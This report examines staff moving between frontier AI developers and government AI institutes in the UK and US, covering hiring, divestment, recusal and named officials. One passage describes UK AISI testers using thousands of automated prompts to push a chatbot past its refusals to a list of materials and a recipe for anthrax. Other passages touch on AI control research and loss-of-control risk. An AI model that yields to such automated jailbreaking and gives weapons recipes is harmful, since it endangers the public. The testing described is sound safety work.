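# Staff movement between frontier AI developers and government AI bodies

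## Who moves between AI developers and governments, and where could it matter in international talks?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since late 2023, several governments have set up bodies to test these models and advise on their risks. Many began as "AI safety institutes" and have since changed their names, so "AI institute" is the general term here.

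The institutes need people who know how advanced models work, and many of those people work for the companies or used to. Some officials later take jobs at the same companies. Movement in either direction between a public body and the industry it oversees or advises on is usually called the revolving door. Critics associate it with regulatory capture, in which public decisions serve the regulated industry's interests over the public's. This can happen without bribery or bad faith if an official sincerely sees a problem the way a former employer does. But a government without staff who know how advanced models work has to rely on the companies' own claims about what their models can do. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," said Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the UK's institute, in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

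The same trade-off comes up when states negotiate about AI. Each delegation arrives with an agreed national position, including technical definitions and red lines (points on which it will not give way). Whoever supplies the technical parts may have come from a developer.

### What an AI institute does

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to its website, it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It tests leading models before and after release, tells policymakers in the UK and allied governments what the models can do, and funds research into making them safer.

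Testing is often adversarial. The Star reported that on one day in spring 2026, four UK AISI experts were trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused to answer direct questions. The team then ran an algorithm that sent it thousands of automated prompts, until it gave a list of materials and a recipe. The institute passes such findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. This work depends on companies' cooperation because the institute has no regulatory power. Its researchers don't receive information about how companies train their top models.

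The work also includes advising and foreign contacts. In mid-2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. In 2025 she travelled to Australia to meet government leaders, and Australia opened its own institute the following year.

The UK AISI's American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The center has had agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since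 May 2026.

### Five kinds of movement

People cross between companies and governments on different terms, and the terms determine who pays them and which ties they keep.

| Kind of movement | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent hire into government | The person gives up the company job and joins the public payroll | Jade Leung, formerly head of OpenAI's governance team, works for the UK AISI |
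| Secondment | An employer posts someone temporarily to another organisation and expects them back | A developer lends a security engineer to an AI institute for a year |
| Unpaid or part-time adviser | The person advises a public body now and then and earns a living elsewhere | A company researcher joins a ministry's expert group, which meets four times a year |
| Dual role | The person holds a public post and a company post at the same time | An executive keeps a company job while serving as a government's AI envoy |
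| Exit to industry | An official leaves government for a company | An institute's head of testing resigns to run safety evaluations at a developer |

Only the first example is a real case; the other four are illustrations. The categories are also not always clear-cut. A "permanent" move means leaving the company for good, but not necessarily staying in government for long, and some UK AISI staff speak of a government "tour of duty". A part-time adviser on a company's payroll may also be in a dual role, if the advisory seat counts as a public post. Leung is not in a dual role in this sense, because both her posts are public. Some schemes cannot yet be categorised. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) note in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that a memorandum Trump signed in June 2026 proposes an AI National Security Strategic Reserve staffed with private-sector talent.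 Its members could be on secondment or in dual roles, depending on whether they keep their company jobs while they serve.

Financial ties are the easiest to see. Someone who leaves a developer may still own its shares, so decisions about the company can affect their wealth. Divestment, which means selling or giving up the financial interest, removes this conflict. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who co-founded the UK AISI and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a possible $900 billion valuation, so divestment can be a very expensive condition of public service.

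Recusal is a narrower measure, in which officials keep their posts but stand aside from decisions that affect a company in which they have an interest. It works when a decision concerns one firm, but less well at a small institute whose work all concerns a handful of developers. An expert there who steps back from everything involving a former employer may have little left to do.

The main tool for managing departures from government is the cooling-off period, a fixed time after leaving office during which certain jobs or activities, such as lobbying former colleagues, are banned or restricted. In the UK, the Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs that former ministers and officials take after government. Officials' conduct is a concern before they leave as well as after, because an official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

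None of these tools changes how a person thinks. An engineer who has sold every share still has a developer's assumptions about which tests are practical and which risks are remote. Much of the engineer's usefulness to the government comes from the experience that formed those assumptions.

### The main settings for international talks

States discuss AI in many places. Five matter most here:

- The AI summit series began at Bletchley Park in the UK in November 2023; its fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), and the United Arab Emirates will host the next in 2028.
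- The network of AI institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members, among them the UK, the US, Japan and the EU but not China; in December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and the UK took over as coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) sets out.
- In EU lawmaking the European Commission proposes a text, which the member states' ministers (meeting as the Council) and the European Parliament then amend and adopt; a recent result, the Digital Omnibus, put off the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.
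- At the United Nations, all 193 member states can take part in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and meets next in New York in May 2027, and a separate scientific panel of 40 experts reports to it.
- The US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue, which the White House announced in September 2026, covers the technology's risks and benefits and comes with a communication channel for AI incidents.

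The US–China talks have moved fastest and are the least settled. China's commerce ministry said in September that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American preparations. The two countries also agreed on a channel for incidents, but the White House did not define "incident" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Before the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two sides would use the dialogue to share methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. They were due to meet again at the G20 summit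 in Miami in mid-December (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

How much a "position" matters depends on what the talks are for. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the US–China dialogue to stay an exchange of technical practice in which neither side trades concessions. Such an exchange leaves less to bargain over, but someone still makes the largely technical choices about which risks go on the agenda and which test methods to show the other side. A position matters more in EU lawmaking, where an agreed definition can become law.

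### How a national position takes shape

Governments rarely publish the papers behind their positions, and practice differs from state to state. A position typically goes through four steps: a technical brief, negotiation between departments, instructions to the delegation, and drafting at the talks. The question of which AI models should count as "frontier" models can illustrate these steps. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, expected the US and China to try to agree on this, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

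Which companies fall under the rules depends on where a state draws the line. It could set a threshold for the computing power used in training, which is fairly easy to check against records but misses a developer that gets strong results from less computing. It could instead use scores from tests of dangerous abilities, which are closer to the actual worry but depend on how the tester runs the test. The network of institutes covered this problem in part of its first guidance document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance is that evaluators need comparable settings and scoring, and a method for drawing out a model's best performance.

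The process starts with a technical brief, in which specialists at an institute or ministry set out the options, the evidence for each and often a recommendation. A former company employee probably has the most room to act at this stage, because the brief determines which options the other participants consider. Someone who has trained large models can warn that a proposed threshold will be obsolete within a year, or that companies could evade it by splitting up a training run. The same person could leave out an option that would be costly for developers, either from self-interest or because nobody at their old firm took it seriously. A reader without that background would have trouble telling these cases apart. Which office writes the brief also matters. Trump's June 2026 order on government access to frontier models before release gave the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies,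 and only a consultative role to CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

Other departments then respond. A trade ministry may worry about exports, a defence ministry about its own use of AI, and a foreign ministry about allies. For talks with the US in Geneva in May 2024, China's delegation drew on five ministries and agencies and a Communist Party foreign affairs office, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). The American side came from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. At this stage a former company employee is one of several participants, though an influential one if the others can't judge the technical claims. Advisers close to a minister or head of government have another chance to influence the position, because disputes that departments can't settle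 tend to go up to that level. Someone who works both at an institute and among a leader's advisers, as Leung did in 2026, has access at both stages, but this isn't evidence that anyone has used such access to change a position.

The bargaining produces instructions for the delegation, which set out the preferred wording, the acceptable fallbacks, the red lines and the points on which negotiators must check with the capital. Ministers or senior officials normally approve these instructions, so a technical specialist has less freedom here than in writing the brief. The specialist can still advise on which fallbacks give up little. Replacing "shall test" with "should test where feasible" may look like a small concession to a diplomat, but an engineer will know whether it leaves the clause with little practical effect.

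When another delegation proposes new wording during talks, somebody has to say within minutes whether it changes the substance. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the 2024 Geneva meeting went badly because the US sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted to politics and trade. The contrast looks less stark in the White House's list of participants, which includes China's science and industry ministries, although Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* (2026) describes them as supporting agencies. Either way, there is a strong case for having specialists present. Triolo wants "lab-level expertise" on both sides of the table, and few people outside the developers have it. But a delegation with only one expert has nobody to check that expert's advice before the wording is agreed.

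Little of this leaves a public record, which makes influence hard to establish. Documenting it requires evidence that connects a particular person to a particular change, such as successive drafts or a participant's account. A person's career history and a result that suits their former employer support only suspicion, because companies have other ways to make their case to governments. Tanner and colleagues report that executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the guests at the G7 summit in France in June 2026, and that leaders discussed regulation with technology executives over lunch. If a government had softened its position the following week, a former OpenAI employee in its science ministry would have been one possible explanation among several.

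The sequence is also shorter in some settings. When the network of institutes drafts testing guidance, the specialists who would elsewhere write the brief may attend the meeting themselves, with fewer departments in between. The United Nations says members of its scientific panel serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. They therefore have no national position to shape, and any company ties would bear on the evidence that reaches every delegation.

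## Why does the UK's AI institute hire from AI developers, and whom has it hired?

For most of the UK AISI's first three years, people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind held its top technical posts. The two best known, Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving, left those posts in 2026, and the institute's two directors now come from government. The institute still recruits from developers, partly because the work is hard and the institute depends on the companies' cooperation.

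### Who has led the institute

Leung left OpenAI in 2023 to become the new institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also made her his AI adviser. She reported to him and the science secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025).

Irving worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, before joining OpenAI in 2017. He later ran a team at DeepMind that worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. He left DeepMind in December 2023, joined the institute as a research director in April 2024 and later became its chief scientist.

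The institute's directors, by contrast, have all come from government. Ollie Ilott, the founding director, had been a senior official in the prime minister's private office. His successor in 2025, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, and had worked in government since 2007. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took the appointment as a sign that the institute would focus on national security.

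Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026 and broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. He plans to move the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, as Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* explains. Most of the institute's leaders changed around the same time.

| Person | Background | Role in spring 2026 | Latest known role, end of November 2026 |
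|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer; prime minister's AI adviser | Vice-chair; security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind | Chief scientist | Chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit |
| Chris Summerfield | University of Oxford | Research director | Research director when the institute listed its leaders in June |
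| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | Interim director | Returned to GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Government adviser and start-up founder | Outside the institute | Director |
| Nate Burnikell | Civil service | Senior official | Chief strategy officer |
| Ian Hogarth | Technology investment | Chair | Chair |

UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that De Zoete and Burnikell started their jobs in August. De Zoete has more experience of diplomacy than of testing models. He advised the prime minister on AI until July 2024 and was the UK's co-lead negotiator for that year's AI summit in Seoul, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*.

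Leung gave up her two full-time posts at the end of September because of personal circumstances. Besides her new advisory roles, she has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) promises a new prime ministerial adviser "in due course" but names no new chief technology officer. Leung, a former OpenAI employee, therefore still advises the centre of government but no longer runs the institute's technical work day to day.

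### Pay and recruitment

The institute had around 250 staff in spring 2026, according to *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, the AI Safety Institute's advert for an official to run its recruitment. Press reports of about 100 employees appear to count only technical staff. The advert also describes a specialist team that seeks out people "who would not normally be available to government", including researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies.

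Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join, The Star reported. For example, someone who turned down $4 million over four years from a developer to earn £145,000 (about $195,000) a year would take a pay cut of roughly 80%. The pay is still high by civil service standards. The deputy director in the advert could earn at most £117,800, so some of the engineers that person recruits may earn more. To pay technical staff this much, the institute adds a "technical talent allowance" to their base pay.

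Slow hiring was a difficulty as well as money. UK law normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs on merit through fair and open competition. The people the institute wanted were used to going from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, can exempt appointments from open competition where the needs of the service justify it. From 2024 it tried out "class approvals" with the institute. A class approval lets a department make several exempt appointments without seeking approval for each one, if the roles and the hiring process meet agreed conditions. For the institute, these included technical and behavioural interviews and regular reports to the Commission. The Commission later raised the number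 of exempt appointments it allowed and extended the method to other organisations.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names the more senior recruits. For April to September 2025, it lists 15 people at the institute, including its heads of testing and alignment and several software engineers. All 15 had temporary 24-month appointments, and none was on secondment. These fixed terms fit the idea of a government "tour of duty". They also mean that the institute must keep replacing or reappointing people, and that many of them know when they will next be looking for a job.

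The list has no column for previous employers, and nobody has published a count of how many UK AISI staff came from AI developers. The institute's descriptions are too vague to produce one. The AI Security Institute website credits the technical staff with experience at "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs", and merges the past employers of even Irving and Summerfield into a single list. The recruitment advert refers to people who "would typically work at frontier AI labs", which includes people who never have. Xander Davies, for example, who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. A useful count would have to separate people like him from those who have worked for a developer, and distinguish a summer internship from five years as a team leader.

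Security vetting limits what some recruits can do. According to its careers page, the AI Security Institute can hire almost any nationality for technical roles, but the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent UK residence, and the highest usually requires ten. Some roles need no clearance, but an engineer who moves from California on a 24-month appointment could be limited to those roles throughout, without access to the most sensitive government material.

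### The case for hiring from developers

Developers leave a lot of what they know about their models out of their papers. Their staff learn which safeguards are weak, which training methods failed and how much effort it takes to get a model's best performance in a test. A tester with that experience is better able to notice when a company's claim is implausible. Hiring people who have trained similar models also partly makes up for what companies don't tell the institute about how they train theirs.

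How much this helps depends on the risk. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026) describes a range of cases. Developers have already built defences against people who want help with biological weapons, so the institute can concentrate on breaking those defences. When it began work on AI control (ways of containing a model even if it has harmful aims), no developer had such defences in place, so its researchers had to simulate some and attack those. Knowledge of company practice is presumably more useful for biological weapons, where there was already a practice to learn from.

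Such knowledge also goes out of date. In June 2026, two and a half years after leaving DeepMind, Irving discussed how developers shape their models' character in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI risk. He could compare Anthropic's approach with OpenAI's, and said he had read the constitution Anthropic wrote for its models, but he said he knew less about what DeepMind was currently doing. If insider knowledge goes out of date this quickly, a government that relies on it has to keep hiring after a first intake of experts like the one in 2023.

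The other main argument for hiring from developers is that it helps the institute get access to unreleased models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) explains that companies share these models voluntarily and that only new legislation could compel them to. The institute therefore has to persuade companies that its testers are competent and will handle the models safely, which should be easier for people whom the companies' own researchers respect. In June 2026, the institute advertised for a chief research officer to lead it jointly with the director, and asked for credibility with frontier laboratories as well as "the intellectual rigour and independence required of a public institution".

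There is some evidence that companies trust the institute. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The UK AISI was the only government body outside the US to get access for safety testing, The Star reported, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But it's hard to say how much of this trust came from hiring. The interim director at the time, Beaumont, came from GCHQ. Relations with the companies also began well above the level of technical staff, since the institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind briefed Sunak in person.

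Good relations with developers also did not protect the institute's access when another government intervened. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute regained access after 17 days. A legal duty on companies to share models would weaken the access argument for hiring their former staff, because testers would no longer need good relations with the companies. Such a duty might not help much against pressure from the US government, because the companies most affected are American.

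A simpler reason to hire from developers is speed, because a government that wants to test this year's models can't wait for new specialists to finish their training. Irving says that within days of arriving he was asked to check technical wording for the Seoul summit's commitments, and he then joined the UK delegation there. His *Why I joined AISI* argues that one more senior researcher also makes a bigger difference in government than at a company. He thought that every kind of safety work was short of people, and technical work close to policy even more so. He asked many people for advice before he moved, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice.

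Nobody has shown that teams with former developer staff find more flaws, or find them faster, than teams without them. Davies, whose team recently broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, had come from a university. A few experienced people may be enough to direct many capable ones who have never worked at a developer. If so, the argument supports hiring some people from developers but gives little guidance on how many.

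### What Irving brought with him

Irving has described one way that hiring from AI developers can go wrong. When he left DeepMind, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. He assumed that most of the research worth doing belonged inside the companies, which have the largest models and the fullest access to them. In May 2026, as he prepared to leave the institute, he called this "a bad take" and said that, "uncharitably", he had reached it with his "AI lab blinders on".

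Irving explains that some research does go most smoothly inside a developer, such as work that needs full-scale training or complete access to a leading model's internals. People who do that research every day can easily come to see it as the research that matters. This, along with a shared culture and some groupthink, leads safety teams at different companies to try a narrow set of strategies. He now thinks independent organisations have far more room to find others.

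This is good evidence that a capable and well-meaning recruit can carry a developer's assumptions into government, because it comes from the person who held them. But the assumption he describes is about where useful research happens, and he doesn't say that he went easy on DeepMind or argued against regulating it. The mistake could still have affected policy, since an adviser who thinks the important safety work has to happen inside companies has less reason to recommend public money for anyone else.

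In practice the institute did the opposite. Its alignment team ran the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme that has made awards to more than 60 teams around the world. Irving's view had changed by the time he left, and two years among officials, lawyers and outside researchers may have helped change it. But he was giving advice throughout those two years, on a growing range of subjects. He estimates that about 80% of his technical advice was on one specialism when he started, and about 20% by the time he finished. He has not identified any advice that the blinders affected in his published accounts, so their effect on policy is only suspected.

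Irving's other views are hard to explain as simple industry capture. Soon after joining, he wrote that market forces constantly push AI companies to choose speed over caution, and that he had felt uneasy doing safety work that might also speed up AI progress. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said that the right time to slow AI development had already passed. People who accept a large pay cut to leave a developer are unlikely to be typical of its staff, and some leave because they disagree with it, but they may still share its expectations about the future of AI. Irving and his former employers all take seriously the prospect of AI that far exceeds human abilities, and an adviser with that view may give less attention to harms that AI already causes. That would influence a government's priorities, though not obviously in a way that serves the companies' interests.

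Irving left for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area, and said he would continue to advise the institute. He co-founded Resolution, a Berkeley nonprofit for alignment research, rather than return to either of his former employers. In *Resolution (fka Sequent)*, the founders gave two reasons for staying outside the companies. It would be easier to speak up if they found that alignment was harder than hoped, and they wanted to avoid being drawn into the same narrow set of approaches. They still expect to need access to the companies' best models, so Resolution will depend on developers' goodwill much as the institute does.

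Besides its chief scientist, the institute lost two members of its alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, to Resolution's founding team, and more were due to follow. Resolution hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first, which is more than the institute's annual budget. A public body that recruits well-known researchers on short terms can evidently lose several at once, and not only to AI developers.

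### Other places to find expertise

Universities are the most obvious alternative source of staff. Summerfield came from Oxford, and Yarin Gal, another former research director, is a professor. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio sits on the advisory board. Academics may have fewer financial ties to developers, although some have worked for them or taken their research money. But universities usually can't offer experience of training and testing models at full scale. The institute can provide some of that experience, since its staff work with unreleased models and have plenty of computing power. It could train academics on the job and rely less on developers over time, if the academics stay long enough.

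Recruits from intelligence agencies such as GCHQ already hold security clearance and understand how hostile states and criminals operate, so they know who might misuse a model. An engineer from an AI developer may not. Beaumont also had a public-sector job to return to, so he had less reason than someone on a fixed-term contract to think about a future employer in the industry. But officials from the security services may give more weight to cyberattacks than to, say, AI's effects on employment, and may be quicker to keep findings secret. The institute already shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

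Career civil servants can do more of the work than one might expect. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, Burnikell was deputy director of the institute's research unit before he became chief strategy officer, and in that role he set research strategy and led the technical research and evaluation teams. He had earlier worked on the government's response to COVID-19 and on Homes for Ukraine, a scheme that housed refugees. An official can decide what the government needs to know and leave the engineering to specialists, but has to rely on them to point out weak results.

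Nonprofit and other independent evaluators often recruit from AI developers too, so hiring technical staff from them may not avoid company ties. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for independent safety audits of leading AI developers (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). Resolution is another example. Someone hired from such a group may have left a developer years ago and sold any shares, which makes a conflict of interest less likely. Their assumptions may or may not have changed since then, as Irving's did.

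The institute has to keep its staff, wherever they come from. In October 2026 it was still inviting prospective research directors to get in touch. After Burnham's changes to Whitehall, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition*. Specialists who have already taken a large pay cut have better-paid jobs to go to if they agree with him.

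## How have the United States and the European Union staffed their AI bodies?

The US institute has had more trouble than the UK AISI in keeping a leader. The Commerce Department chose two directors in April 2026, and both had gone by the end of July. Two former employees of AI developers also became the subject of public disputes there, though neither dispute was about favours to an old employer. The EU's AI Office has legal powers over developers that the British and American institutes lack. It planned to fill many of its posts from inside the European Commission.

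| Person | Background | Role at the US institute | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | White House economic adviser | Director, February 2024 to February 2025 | Later joined Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI until 2021, then a nonprofit | Head of AI safety from 2024, later senior technical adviser | Joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026 |
| Collin Burns | OpenAI, then Anthropic | Chosen as director in April 2026 | Lost the post within days |
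| Chris Fall | Energy Department, then MITRE, a research nonprofit | Director, April to July 2026 | Resigned |
| Arvind Raman | Dean of engineering at Purdue University | Acting director since July 2026 | Also runs the institute's parent agency |

### The first leaders

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. Kelly, its first director, had advised President Biden on economic policy. An official told TIME that she had worked on his executive order on AI from the beginning. Like the UK institute's founding director, she came from the staff of the head of government, not from a developer.

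Christiano attracted the most attention of the technical recruits. At OpenAI he led alignment research and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which a model learns from people's judgments of its answers to give the kind they prefer. After leaving, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and started a project to test advanced models independently of their makers. That project is now part of METR, a separate organisation.

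In March 2024, before Christiano's appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff were threatening to resign over it. The staff reportedly objected to his ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others as much as possible, and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. They feared these ties, rather than his years at OpenAI, would compromise the institute's objectivity. Critics of effective altruism say its concern with AI catastrophe distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation. One source also alleged that officials had rushed the hiring through without telling anyone.

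This is weak evidence of a staff revolt. VentureBeat's story relied on at least two anonymous sources, whom it described as having direct knowledge of the situation but not as NIST employees. It included no reply from NIST, and Kelly, Christiano and Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had not answered VentureBeat's questions before publication. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who spoke on the record, considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for the work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks that Biden's order required. But he also understood why scientists at a measurement agency would be uneasy about a programme to test for hypothetical risks.

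The Commerce Department went ahead with Christiano's appointment. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, above all for abilities that matter to national security, according to the department's announcement, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Raimondo called the new leaders "the best in their fields" and did not mention the reported objections.

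Christiano was the only one of the five people in that announcement whose biography listed work at a frontier AI developer. The others came from the Commerce Department, the White House, Stanford University and the University of Southern California. Mark Latonero, who took charge of the institute's international work, had been deputy director of a White House AI office and had earlier advised NIST on international cooperation. Latonero could still have passed Christiano's guidance on testing to other governments.

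### Kelly's move to Anthropic

As director, Kelly oversaw the agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test their models before release. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that she left in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. She later joined Anthropic, where she is head of beneficial deployments, according to her profile at Concordia.

Critics of the revolving door worry about cases like Kelly's, in which an official makes an agreement with a company and later works for it. The evidence shows that she moved to Anthropic, but not that she had a future job in mind when she negotiated the agreements. The change of president gave her an ordinary reason to leave. The agreements also covered Anthropic's main rival, and they gave the government access to models instead of giving the companies money or exemptions. They were still worth something to Anthropic,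 because a company can benefit from being able to say that the government has tested its models.

Press reports in February 2025 said that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and Fortune (2025) concluded that the AI Safety Institute was "effectively done for". The institute survived, and in June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it CAISI and complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. Christiano stayed on under the new administration.

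### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Burns to run the center. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and had worked at Anthropic since December 2024. He was out of the job within days, and there are two accounts of what happened.

According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department said it had picked someone else while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. The Washington Post, however, reported that officials had asked Burns to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology.

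The accounts differ on whether Burns ever held the post. Mitchell's article originally said that Burns would leave CAISI, but a correction withdrew this. ABC News carried a later report that the center's director "was hired and then fired within days", which is closer to the Post's version. The accounts don't contradict each other on why he was removed, because "a different direction" is vague enough to be compatible with the Post's explanation.

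That explanation also fits the politics of the time. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that it could not use the company's models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company challenged this in court. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, no other AI company, including Chinese ones, had faced equivalent sanctions. The R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, as saying in June that the administration's AI priorities seemed to have shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic". The hostility was not uniform, since the National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model in the month Burns lost the job.

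Burns's job at Anthropic was on his LinkedIn profile, so the White House could have learned of it at any time. If the Post's account is right, the Commerce Department probably knew about the job and saw no problem with it, and the White House checked only after he had been chosen.

There was also a reasonable ethical argument against Burns, though the department did not make it in public. He would have come almost directly from Anthropic, whose models the center tests, and he might still have owned shares in the company. If he had recused himself from everything to do with Anthropic, his deputies would have had to run a large part of the center's most important work. But divestment and recusal are the usual remedies, and the same objection would apply equally to someone from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

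So a past employer can disqualify a candidate for political reasons as well as ethical ones. A government in dispute with a developer may treat that company's former staff as partisans, whatever they think of the dispute. Candidates have to consider that they could give up a developer's salary for a government post, then lose the post because of a dispute that began after they accepted it. A government that turns away people from companies it dislikes, but keeps hiring from others, also gets a skewed view of the industry. One case isn't enough to establish that either effect is widespread, but the second could matter in international talks, where a delegation may have only one or two people who have trained large models.

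### Chris Fall and Arvind Raman

The department instead chose Fall, who had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House, and then spent nearly four years at MITRE. None of these jobs was at a frontier AI developer.

An episode before he resigned shows why that could be useful. The Commerce Department put export controls on new Anthropic models because it worried about their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and lifted the controls about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that Anthropic defended itself by saying the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Burns had been in charge, Anthropic's opponents could easily have dismissed their verdict as a favour from a former colleague.

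Fall resigned in July after about three months. A Commerce official told the news site Axios that his appointment had always been temporary (*Scoop*, 2026), but in April the department had simply called him "the next Director". Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent successor "in the coming weeks", but hadn't done so by early November.

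### Christiano's seat at OpenAI

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He also joined its safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across the whole organisation, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. In announcing these appointments, the foundation described him as a current senior adviser at CAISI.

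Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes Christiano's government job in the past tense. The foundation's version, in which he still has the job, is more likely to be right. A footnote in its announcement says that as an adviser he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, which would be pointless if he had left. He therefore appears to hold both roles, and to have given up the kind of work that the government hired him to do in 2024.

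In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that rapid progress in AI could lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion", and he said outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

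The administration reportedly would not accept Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as director, but it has apparently accepted Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's parent, as an adviser. An adviser has less power than a director, and Christiano has agreed to stand aside from many matters. But a current board seat is a stronger conflict of interest than a former job, which makes the Post's political explanation for Burns's removal more believable.

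### The center in November 2026

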